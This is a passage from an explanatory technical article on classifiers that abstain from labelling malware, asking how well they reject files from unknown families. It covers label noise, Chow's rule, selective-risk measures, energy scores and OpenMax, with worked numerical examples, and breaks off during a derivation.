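# Abstaining classifiers in security and how well they separate unknown families from known ones

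## The task: known families, unknown families and the choice not to answer

Malware classification sorts malicious files into groups called families. Antivirus companies and researchers do much of this work with machine learning. They train a program on files whose families are already known, and the program then assigns one of those families to each new file. Similar programs classify phone apps and network traffic. The AV-TEST institute counts over 450,000 new malware samples a day (cited in Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, *AURORA*, 2025), and some of them belong to families that no training set contains.

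An abstaining classifier, also called a classifier with a reject option, can decline to label a file and pass it to a human analyst. A family is known if the classifier's training data contain it and unknown otherwise, even if analysts have tracked it for years. The classifier's value against unknown families depends on how many of their files it rejects and how many ordinary files it also rejects.

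### What a family is and who names it

Analysts usually define a malware family as a set of files that descend from the same source code. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *ClarAVy*, so when malware authors revise their code to add functions or escape detection, the new files belong to the same family. *Beyond the Virus* (2020), a study of coronavirus-themed mobile malware, instead groups apps by similar attack techniques, which could put two separately written banking trojans into one family because both show fake login screens.

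Even when families are defined by source code, someone has to decide when a modified copy counts as a new family. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) counted a descendant as separate when it had gained significant functions and later reports gave it a different name. It treated a mere rebranding, such as Babax to Osno, as an alias.

Labels are most reliable when an analyst takes the file apart, but this takes ten hours on average for a sample nobody has seen before. Joyce and colleagues therefore took the labels for their MOTIF dataset from published analyses. They went through thousands of reports by 14 security organisations and kept the 644 that met their conditions, which gave them 3,095 Windows files in 454 families. Those families had 968 names in total, including 15 for the WannaCry ransomware.

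Most larger datasets take their labels from antivirus products instead. A researcher submits a file to VirusTotal, a service that scans it with about 70 products, and gets back a list of strings. Joyce and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report in which one product returns "TR/Andromeda.B", another "Win32/Gamarue.1234" and a third "W32.TrojanDownloader.Wauchos.A". All three names refer to the same family. Another product reports only that the file is malicious, and one wrongly names the Zbot family.

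AVClass, a popular free tool, boils such a list down to one name. It splits each string into words, discards those that describe behaviour or file type, replaces aliases with a standard name and picks the name with the most votes. Its successor, which *AVClass2* (2020) introduced, keeps the descriptive words as tags. Both find aliases by counting how often two names turn up together. For names $a$ and $b$, the relevant share is

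$$\frac{\text{reports that contain both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{reports that contain } a}.$$

AVClass merges two names if a high share of the reports containing one also contain the other, even if the reverse is not true. ClarAVy, a rival tool from Joyce and colleagues, by default requires a share above 95% in both directions before it merges names with dissimilar spellings. The stricter rule protects small families, because a one-way rule can merge a small new family into a large old one if nearly every report on the new family also contains the old one's name.

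These tools do poorly when checked against expert labels. AVClass named 46.78% of the MOTIF files correctly in 2021 and 51.41% in the 2025 comparison, where ClarAVy reached 64.16%. No method of counting votes could have done very well, because for 18.64% of the files, no product gave the right name. MOTIF is a hard collection, with nearly a third of its files attributed to groups behind targeted attacks, so the tools may do better on everyday malware. But they also do poorly on Android malware. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took labels for 8,172 samples in 187 families from expert reports, and AVClass2 contradicted the experts on 42.51% of the samples it named. Agreement between tools doesn't guarantee a correct name either. Where AVClass2 and ClarAVy both named a family, they gave the same wrong one 25.38% of the time.

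How much a naming error harms a test on unknown families depends on the direction of the error. An old family may carry a new name. A researcher who removes "Gamarue" from the training data but leaves in "Andromeda", another name for the same family, has not removed the family. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) compared AVClass names for 1,196 files with names from YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to recognise malware. The two naming schemes had three names in common, and the files under one YARA name fell under 4.2 AVClass names on average. Names also change over time. For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), Dambra, Han and colleagues fetched fresh antivirus reports for 239,417 files 54 days after they had finished collecting, and AVClass2 put 9.7% of the same files in a different family.

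The opposite error is to label a new family with an old family's name. Both AVClass2 and ClarAVy labelled many samples of the Android banking trojan Godfather as Cerberus, its predecessor. Of 168 files that ClarAVy wrongly labelled as Zeus, 133 came from offshoots of Zeus such as Citadel and Gameover Zeus. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) reports 85 macOS samples of the password stealer Banshee that antivirus products had labelled as the better-known AMOS. Decompiling the files revealed a separate codebase. AVClass2 gave no family name to 55.27% of the malicious files in the paper's collection, partly because its list of names omits several families active on macOS. A study that excludes unnamed files is therefore probably leaving out new families.

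Dambra and colleagues are more confident in such labels. Across 670 families, they found almost no correlation between how far antivirus products agreed on a family's name and how well a classifier recognised that family, which they took as support for AVClass2. The argument is weak because they trained and graded the classifier on labels from the same tool, so a consistently wrong name would have counted as correct. When Bai and colleagues trained on tool-made labels and graded against the experts' labels, accuracy fell from over 96% to about 60% at best. Part of that drop reflects only differences in naming, since a score that ignores names and measures whether the right files are grouped together fell less, from about 97% to between 76% and 87%, depending on the source of the labels. A test of rejection depends more on the groups than on the names, so noisy labels make it less accurate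 but not worthless.

### Why an ordinary classifier must give an old name

A typical neural network computes one raw score for each family in its training data, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $l_c(x)$ as the raw score of file $x$ for family $c$, the probability is

$$S_c(x)=\frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}.$$

The sum in softmax covers only the known families, so their probabilities always add up to one and nothing remains for "none of these". For example, if a file has raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three families, softmax gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. A file that resembles none of the three might have raw scores of −8, −9 and −10, but it would get the same probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The network would assign both files to the first family with the same apparent confidence.

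Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) showed the effect with images in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. They trained a network on the ten handwritten digits and then fed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network assigned most of the characters a high probability of being some digit. Dambra and colleagues found a somewhat more hopeful result for malware when they ran a classifier for 670 families on files from families outside its training data. The classifier still had to divide its probability among the 670 known families, but it did so more evenly than for files from those families. This difference is between groups of files, so it doesn't show how many individual files a threshold could separate.

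A selective classifier builds on such differences. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, define it as a pair $(h,g)$, where $h$ is an ordinary classifier and $g(x)$ equals 1 if the system releases the answer and 0 if it abstains. Usually $g$ compares a confidence score with a threshold. The operator sets this threshold on a calibration set of labelled files kept out of training, or can derive it from the costs of errors and rejections. The classifier $h$ still assigns every file to a known family, and $g$ only determines whether the system releases that answer.

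One could instead train an extra class called "unknown" on miscellaneous files. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a system for sorting security alerts, does this for a malware dataset, where the extra class holds benign files and malware from the rare "tail" of the data. For network attacks, the system has no such class and abstains when its highest softmax probability is low. *VX-One* reports the two results separately because the extra class gives a probability for something the model has trained on, while low confidence on an attack family left out of training only suggests that the input fits the known families badly. Dhamija and colleagues also tried an extra class, which they trained on handwritten letters. Their model then assigned most Devanagari characters to that class but still classified many as digits.

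### Ambiguity, drift and new families

A classifier may need to reject a file because it lies between two known families. For example, two trojans built from the same leaked code may have features too similar for the classifier to tell them apart. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this ambiguity rejection. They point out that more training data may not help, because the classes may overlap or the model may be too simple to draw the true boundary. Their other category, novelty rejection, covers any input that differs greatly from the training data. They list drift as one of several causes of such differences.

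In security, it is useful to divide novelty further, into changed files from known families and files from unknown families. Concept drift is any change over time between the training data and the incoming data. Malware authors adapt to detectors and legitimate software evolves, as Herzog and colleagues note, so files can drift away from the training data even when no new family appears. Suppose someone wraps a known trojan in a new packer, a program that compresses or encrypts the code. The file now looks unlike the training data, but its correct label is still on the classifier's list, whereas every label on the list is wrong for a file from a family absent from training.

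Each case needs a different response. An analyst can resolve an ambiguous file by choosing between two existing labels. Drift within old families calls for new training samples under the old labels, while a new family needs its own label and perhaps a new response from the network's defenders. If a system reports only "rejected", the analyst has to work out which case applies.

A score that suits one of these purposes may also fail at another. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) gives an example from fetal ultrasound. Models trained to identify the scanner were better at detecting shifted images. But when the researchers used these models' uncertainty to decide which images a classifier of anatomical views should decline, accuracy on the remaining images was lower than with uncertainty from models trained on the views themselves. Herzog and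 colleagues found a related failure in Android malware. CADE, a detector that treats distance from known classes as a warning sign, gave low warning scores to many files that it misclassified, because they lay close to the centre of a class. A new family that borrows most of its code from an old one could get low scores for the same reason.

### The measures

Coverage is the share of all files on which the system gives an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the notation of Pugnana and colleagues, coverage is the expected value of $g(X)$, written $\phi(g)$, and selective risk is

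$$R(h,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(X),Y)\,g(X)\right]}{\phi(g)},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is any good, lowers selective risk too. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it is the AURC, and lower is better.

AURC measures how well the confidence score ranks a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier mislabels one of five files, and the system accepts them in order of decreasing confidence. If the mistake has the lowest confidence, the selective risk (the error rate among accepted files) is zero until the fifth file, when it reaches 20%, and the average over the five steps is 0.04. If the mistake has the highest confidence, the risks are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, and the average is 0.46. Accuracy without rejection is 80% in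 both cases. Herzog and colleagues use AURC on Android malware because it captures this difference. However, AURC does not distinguish a misclassified file from a known family from a file that belongs to an unknown one, and a classifier can achieve an excellent AURC on a test set that contains no unknown families, which gives no information about how it handles them.

Unknown recall is the share of files from unknown families that the system rejects. It means little without the share of known files rejected at the same threshold. In an early experiment on MOTIF, Joyce and colleagues withheld 131 files, each the only member of its family, along with 297 files from families that stayed in training, and ran three standard outlier detectors on both sets. Isolation Forest flagged nothing. Local Outlier Factor flagged 20.6% of the new files, and a one-class support vector machine flagged 38.2%.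 The published precision figures imply that these two also flagged about 25% and 55% of the known files. Both therefore rejected a larger share of known files than of new ones, and an analyst would have found more new families by picking the same number of files at random.

The AUROC compares the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown file has a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen known file, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A stricter figure is the FPR (false positive rate) at 95% unknown recall. The tester lowers the rejection threshold until the system rejects 95% of unknown files, then measures the share of known files it also rejects. Some papers instead treat known files as the positive class, so their "FPR at 95%" is the share of unknown files the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones.

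AUROC ignores whether the accepted files get the right names. A system could separate new from old perfectly while confusing half of the old families with one another, an objection that *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) raises for image recognition. The open-set classification rate, or OSCR, which Dhamija and colleagues proposed, brings the names back in. For each threshold it pairs two shares:

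- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known files that the system both accepts and names correctly;
- the false positive rate, which here means the share of unknown files that it accepts under some old name.

The curve plots the first share against the second. Researchers often summarize it by the area under it, which can never exceed the classifier's ordinary accuracy on known files. *GHOST* (2025) warns that this area, like AUROC, averages over all thresholds, while a working system uses only one. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports both the area and the correct classification rate at the point where 5% of unknowns get through. The second number is closer to what an operator needs. Both measures can hide poor performance on small families. In the collection of Bai and colleagues, ten families supply 52.48% of the samples and 91 families have fewer than ten samples each, so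 a classifier could reject every file from dozens of known families and barely change either measure.

### Ten thousand files

Suppose 10,000 files arrive, 200 of them from a family that the classifier has never seen. The threshold accepts 95% of known files, and unknown recall is 80%. Of the 9,800 known files, the system accepts 9,310 and rejects 490. Of the 200 unknown files, it accepts 40 and rejects 160. It answers on 9,350 files, a coverage of 93.5%, and sends the other 650 to analysts. Of those 650 files, 24.6% are from the unknown family. A random selection of 650 files would contain 13 such files on average.

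Suppose also that 9,120 of the accepted known files get the right name. The wrong answers are then 190 known files with the wrong label and 40 unknown files, for which any known family's label is wrong. Selective risk is therefore 230 out of 9,350, or 2.5%. On the OSCR curve, this threshold gives a correct classification rate of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 20%. The AUROC could still be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99, depending on how the system ranks files above and below this threshold.

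Catching more of the new family may send many more known files to the analysts. If the system has to reject 30% of known files to reach 95% unknown recall, the queue grows from 650 files to 3,130, of which 190 are from the new family. The increase consists of 30 files from the new family and 2,450 known files. The same system has an "FPR at 95%" of 30% under the definition used here, but 20% in a paper that treats known files as positive.

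Prevalence changes the queue even if the classifier stays the same. With 5% of known files rejected and 80% unknown recall throughout, the results are:

| Unknown files in 10,000 | Known files rejected | Unknown files rejected | Queue | New share of queue | Coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 450 | 800 | 1,250 | 64.0% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 490 | 160 | 650 | 24.6% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 495 | 80 | 575 | 13.9% | 94.3% |
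| 20 | 499 | 16 | 515 | 3.1% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 500 | 4 | 504 | 0.8% | 95.0% |

In general, if unknown files make up a share $\pi$ of the stream, unknown recall is $r$ and the system rejects a share $f$ of known files, the new share of the queue is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

When new files are rare, their share of the queue depends mostly on $f$, the fraction of known files the system rejects. With 20 unknown files in 10,000, the system would have to cut $f$ from 5% to about 0.5%, at the same recall, to keep new files at a quarter of the queue. AUROC and unknown recall are the same in every row of the table, so neither measures how much of an analyst's time goes to malware from known families. Test sets often contain a far larger share of unknown files than a live stream would. In the MOTIF experiment, 31% of the files were unknown.

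Wrong labels distort the same figures. If the 40 accepted "unknown" files belong to an old family under a new alias, the classifier may have named them correctly, and it rejected all 160 files that were really new, so true recall is 100% even though measured recall is 80%. If 85 of the 490 rejected "known" files belong to a new family labeled with an old name, as Banshee was labeled AMOS, the test counts 85 correct rejections as false alarms.

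## Thresholds on the classifier's own confidence

The simplest abstaining classifier rejects every file whose highest family probability falls below a fixed threshold. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the conditions under which this rule is optimal. His argument applies to errors among known families but not to files whose true family is not one of them.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs $d$. Let $p(c\mid x)$ be the true probability that file $x$ belongs to family $c$. If the system answers, its best choice is the most probable family. That answer is wrong with probability $1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$, which is also its expected cost. A rejection costs $d$ whatever the file turns out to be. The system should therefore reject when

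$$1-\max_c p(c\mid x)>d.$$

Choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each file also minimizes the average loss, so no other rule can do better if the probabilities are right. For the earlier file, with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%, answering has an expected loss of $1-0.665=0.335$, so the system rejects the file if the rejection loss is 0.2 and accepts it if the rejection loss is 0.4. With $k$ families, the highest probability is always at least $1/k$, so the system never rejects a file if the rejection loss is above $1-1/k$.

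Some mistakes often do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general rule that replaces the probability of error with the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of an answer for a given file. Suppose a file has a 90% chance of being adware and a 10% chance of being ransomware. Calling ransomware "adware" has a loss of 20, and the opposite mistake has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 2 for answering "adware" and 0.9 for answering "ransomware", so the system should answer "ransomware" unless rejecting the file has a loss below 0.9.

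*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule depends only on whether a class has a probability above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Errors near the threshold do matter, though, and a neural network supplies only estimates of these probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that used remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which would be hard to set for a malware family with fewer than ten samples.

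A single threshold can reject a disproportionate share of examples from rare classes. Pugnana and colleagues studied seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the examples. When they set coverage to 70%, 11 of their 18 methods cut the rarer class's share of the accepted examples to less than half its normal level. If malware classifiers behave in the same way, much of what analysts have to review will come from small, known families.

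### Fixing the risk or the coverage

Few security teams could say how bad a rejection is relative to a wrong label. Two later formulations don't require this comparison. One sets a maximum selective risk and maximises coverage, and the other sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. The second suits a team that can examine only a limited number of rejected files a day.

Suppose a classifier's answers for five files have error probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. With a target risk of 4%, the system can accept the first four, because their average error probability is exactly 4%. With a target coverage of 80%, it should accept the same four. Chow's rule also accepts only these four for any rejection cost between 0.10 and 0.40. Franc and colleagues prove that, in general, all three formulations have an optimal solution that accepts files below some threshold on the conditional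 risk and rejects files above it. For files exactly at the threshold, the system may have to accept at random to meet its target.

However, the threshold can be well above the target risk. In the example, with a 4% target, the classifier accepts a file with a 10% chance of error because the safer files keep the average within the target. An operator who wants every answer to be at least 96% reliable should use Chow's rule with $d=0.04$, which accepts only three files.

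Setting a threshold for coverage is easy and requires no labels. For 95% coverage, the operator runs the classifier on the calibration set and takes the confidence score that 5% of the files fall below. On the multi-class datasets of Pugnana and colleagues, four methods, including a plain threshold on the highest probability, never fell more than two percentage points below the target coverage. Setting a threshold for risk is harder because it depends on how many errors remain among the accepted files, and a small sample may contain few errors by chance.

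### Guaranteed-risk selection

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this kind of luck. Their algorithm takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled calibration files, a target risk $r^*$ and a small probability of failure $\delta$. It then searches for the lowest threshold that it can certify:

1. Sort the calibration files from least to most confident.
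2. Take the file in the middle of the current search range and use its confidence as the trial threshold.
3. Count the $n$ calibration files at or above the threshold and the $k$ errors among them.
4. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate.
5. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, which accepts more files. Otherwise try a higher one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ rounds, then return the last threshold and its bound.

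The bound in step 4 is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{\lceil\log_2 m\rceil}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ files if the true error rate is $b$. The algorithm finds the value of $b$ at which so few errors would be very unlikely. It divides $\delta$ by the number of rounds because each threshold it tries is another chance to get a low error count by luck. This keeps the total probability of failure to at most $\delta$.

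The guarantee requires a fair amount of data. With 5,000 calibration files there are 13 rounds, so $\delta=0.001$ leaves about 0.000077 for each. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration files it accepts, it must accept at least 943 of them before the bound drops below 1%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The network was 93.54% accurate without rejection. With a target error rate of 1%, it accepted 78.56% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a stronger network with a 2% target accepted 25.85% of images and got 1.64% of those wrong.

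Pugnana and colleagues had less success with strict targets. They set the target at a tenth of the error rate from always guessing the most common class. The actual error averaged almost three times the target with the worst confidence score they tried, and about a third of the target with the best. One likely reason for the excess error is that the guarantee covers the bound the algorithm returns, which can be above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a badly skewed confidence score can leave the bound far from the target. An operator should therefore check the returned bound before relying on the threshold.

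The proof also assumes that calibration files and later files are drawn independently from the same distribution. A new family violates this assumption, as does drift in an old one. In the earlier stream of 10,000 files, the system mislabelled 2.04% of the known files it accepted. A calibration set of known families would measure this rate, but accepted files from the new family raised the actual selective risk to 2.5%. With 1,000 unknown files in the stream and the same rates, the system would accept 200 unknown files and 8,550 known ones, and it would mislabel about 174 of the known ones. Its selective risk would be 4.3%, more than twice the measured rate, and more calibration data from the old families would not reveal the increase.

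### A confident answer for a missing family

Suppose the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 to its three families, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a rejection. Under Chow's rule, the system accepts the file because the expected loss from answering is 0.03, which is below 0.1. But if the file's true family is not one of the three, the answer is wrong and the loss is 1.

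Chow's rule is sound here, but the system applies it to the wrong probabilities. The 0.97 is the probability of the first family assuming that one of the three is correct. If there is a 60% chance that the file belongs to none of them, the first label has only a $0.97\times0.4=38.8\%$ chance of being right. Given that probability, Chow's rule would reject the file.

No threshold on the classifier's highest probability can separate unknown families from known ones in every case. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which a file fits all the known classes equally well. With four known families, each gets a probability of 25%, whether the file has a 1% or a 99% chance of belonging to an unknown family. Any threshold must therefore accept both kinds of file or reject both. A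 real network may do better, depending on the network and the data.

### Maximum probability, entropy and energy

The most common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_c S_c(x)$. Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

$$H(x)=-\sum_c S_c(x)\log S_c(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one family has all the probability and highest when every family has the same share, so a system that uses it rejects files with high entropy. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Entropy doesn't help with the confident mistake above, because the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of only 0.15, and the maximum for three families is 1.10.

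Maximum probability has proved hard to beat for catching ordinary errors. In the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, an ensemble of separately trained networks, which used the average of their maximum probabilities as its score, had the best average rank for errors at every coverage level. A single network with the same kind of score came close behind, and at least nine methods at each level were statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble.

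The order changed when they replaced the test images with random pixels, all of which an ideal system would reject. None of the 16 methods they tried rejected every random image on all 20 image datasets. The ensemble accepted 35.3% of the random images on average when it used maximum probability, and 22.1% when it used the entropy of the networks' outputs. The score that was better at finding errors was therefore worse at finding inputs from outside the training data. Random pixels are an extreme case, and a new malware family would look much more like the old ones.

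Energy uses the raw scores $l_c(x)$ directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_c e^{l_c(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant, usually 1. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the system rejects files whose energy is high. (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, prints the same formula but gives the direction the other way round.) The earlier files with raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −8, −9, −10 had identical softmax probabilities, and so identical entropies too. Their energies are −2.41 and 7.59.

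Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph a maximum probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, maximum probability rejected 49% of the unfamiliar images on average and energy rejected 67%. Energy improved the overall ranking much less. The average AUROC rose from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

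One argument for thresholding on energy is that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. This argument is incomplete, because adding the same number to all of a file's raw scores changes its energy but leaves its softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly control the overall level of the scores, so whether energy separates new malware families from known ones needs to be tested on each classifier.

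Liu and colleagues also trained the network to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, by penalizing familiar images with energy above one limit and miscellaneous outside images with energy below another. The share of unfamiliar images that the system accepted fell from 33% to 3.3%. However, this training requires a large collection of outside examples, and a new family may not resemble any of them.

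### Open-space risk

A different approach limits how far from its training examples a family's label can apply. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) starts from the support vector machine, a classifier that in its linear form separates one class from the others with a flat boundary. It gives that class's label to everything on one side of the boundary, no matter how far away it is. If the boundary separates dogs from birds and frogs, the classifier labels a raccoon on the dogs' side a dog.

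They call the region far from known examples open space. For a recogniser $f$ that outputs 1 for the class of interest and 0 otherwise, they define open-space risk as

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o}f(x)\,dx}.$$

$O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both the class's training examples and the open space labelled as that class. The ratio is the share of the labelled region that lies far from any training example. Open-set recognition minimises $R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ measures errors on the training data and $\lambda_r$ weights them.

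Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 100, a family's training files have values from 4 to 6, and anything from 3 to 7 counts as near. A recogniser that names the family for every value above 3 labels a stretch of length 97, of which 93 is open space, so its open-space risk is 96%. Adding a second boundary at 8 shortens the stretch to 5, of which 1 is open space, and lowers the risk to 20%. Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine similarly adds a second plane parallel to the first.

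The definition of open-space risk does not specify what counts as far or which features to use when measuring distance. It also measures only volume, regardless of where new files are likely to appear. A new family that reuses an old one's code may fall among the old family's files, where even a recogniser with zero open-space risk would accept it.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applies the idea to neural networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a calculation that adds an "unknown" class without retraining the network.

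In its first stage, OpenMax finds a centre for each family by averaging the raw score vectors of the training files that the network classified correctly. It then measures each file's distance from this centre and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest). The fitted curve converts any distance into a number $W$ between 0 and 1 that indicates how extreme that distance is for the family.

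When a new file arrives, OpenMax ranks the families by raw score and reduces the scores of the top $\alpha$. In the version that matches the paper's description, the family in place $i$, with raw score $v_i$, keeps a fraction

$$\omega_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}W_i$$

of its score. (The printed algorithm has the complementary exponential in place of $W_i$, which would penalise typical files instead of extreme ones.) The unknown class receives everything the others lose, $\sum_i v_i(1-\omega_i)$. An ordinary softmax over the revised scores then gives the final probabilities.

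Raw scores of 5, 1.12 and 0.43 produce the earlier probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Let $\alpha=3$, and suppose the file is so far from the first two families that $W=0.99$ for both. The third family's weight is zero. The first family's score drops from 5 to 1.7, the second's drops from 1.12 to 0.75, and the unknown class gets a score of 3.67. After softmax, the unknown class has a probability of 81% and the first family has 11%, so the system rejects the file. If the file were typical of the first family, with $W=0.05$, that family would keep 96% and the unknown class would get about 1%.

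OpenMax also rejects a file if its highest probability is below a threshold. Bendale and Boult kept this test because an unknown class closely related to a known one can produce scores near the known class's average. They write that the system will probably not reject unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones, such as a different type of shark. In malware, the equivalent would be an offshoot of a known family such as Zeus.

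The OpenMax evaluation used 50,000 ImageNet images from known classes, 15,000 from 360 categories absent from training, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which other researchers had generated to be unrecognizable to people but confidently classified by networks. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, or 4.3% of the 80,000. This difference is a poor measure of performance on new classes alone, because half of the images that should have been rejected were artificial, and OpenMax did especially well on those.

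The method is awkward to use on malware. Bendale and Boult chose its settings with the help of sample images from unknown classes, so a security team would need a stand-in for future families. The method also needs enough files per family to fit a curve to the largest distances, and dozens of families in the Android collection of Bai and colleagues are too small to supply even the 20 distances. A single average may also describe a family badly if its files come in several distinct forms, such as those produced by different packers. CADE also relies on distances, but it first trains a separate space in which to measure them.

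### A combined rule for errors and novelty

Narasimhan and colleagues return to weighting each kind of error and include unknown files from the start. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of known files and $P_{\text{out}}$ that of unknown ones. Rejecting a known file has weight $c_{\text{in}}$, accepting an unknown one has weight $c_{\text{out}}$, and mislabelling a known one has weight $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$. Rejecting an unknown file has weight zero.

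For a given file $x$, the cost of accepting is

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1-\max_c P_{\text{in}}(c\mid x)\bigr)P_{\text{in}}(x)+c_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}(x),$$

and the cost of rejecting is $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. The system should reject when the first is larger. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule:

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1-\max_c P_{\text{in}}(c\mid x)\bigr)+c_{\text{out}}\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

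The first term grows when the known families are hard to tell apart, and the second grows when the file is more typical of unknown data than of known data. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, only the first term remains, and the rule becomes Chow's with $d=c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. If $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ add up to 1, errors among known families have no weight and the rule depends only on the ratio.

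With $c_{\text{in}}=0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, mislabelling has a weight of 0.6, and the system rejects any file whose two terms add up to more than 0.1:

| Highest known-family probability | $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$ | Error term | Novelty term | Sum | Decision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.033 | Accept |
| 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.018 | 0.600 | 0.618 | Reject |
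| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.270 | 0.015 | 0.285 | Reject |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.120 | Reject |

The system now rejects the confident mistake in the second row. In the last row, neither term alone would be enough to reject the file, so two separate thresholds at 0.1 would have let it through.

The weights also have to reflect how common unknown files are. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 for any file, rejecting a known file costs 0.1, and unknown files make up a share $\pi$ of the stream. The system should then reject when

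$$1-\max_c P_{\text{in}}(c\mid x)+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>0.1.$$

Rejecting a file whose highest probability is 0.97 is worthwhile only if the ratio exceeds about 3.4 when 2% of files are unknown, or about 35 when 0.2% are. The rarer new families are, the more unusual a file must be to justify rejecting it.

### Why the unknown density is hard to estimate

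The rule's ratio requires $P_{\text{out}}$, the distribution of files from families nobody has collected yet. An alternative is to use $P_{\text{in}}$ alone and reject files that are improbable under it, which amounts to assuming that unknown files are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that density estimates from deep generative models are unreliable for this purpose. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* reports a comparison in which a likelihood ratio separates known from unknown inputs better than density alone.

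Narasimhan and colleagues first tried substituting an existing novelty score for the ratio, and the result depended heavily on the score. With ImageNet as the known data, they tested two scores on eight collections of unfamiliar images, using equal shares of known and unfamiliar images in each test. They measured the area under a risk-coverage curve that also counts accepted unfamiliar images as errors. With one score, the combined rule beat plain maximum probability on five collections and lost on three; with the other, it lost on all eight. The formula is optimal only with the correct ratio, and a poor substitute can be worse than leaving the novelty term out.

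Their second method learns the ratio from unlabelled files collected during use, which contain both known and unknown examples. If a share $\pi_{\text{mix}}$ of this mixture is known, then

$$\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}=\pi_{\text{mix}}+(1-\pi_{\text{mix}})\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

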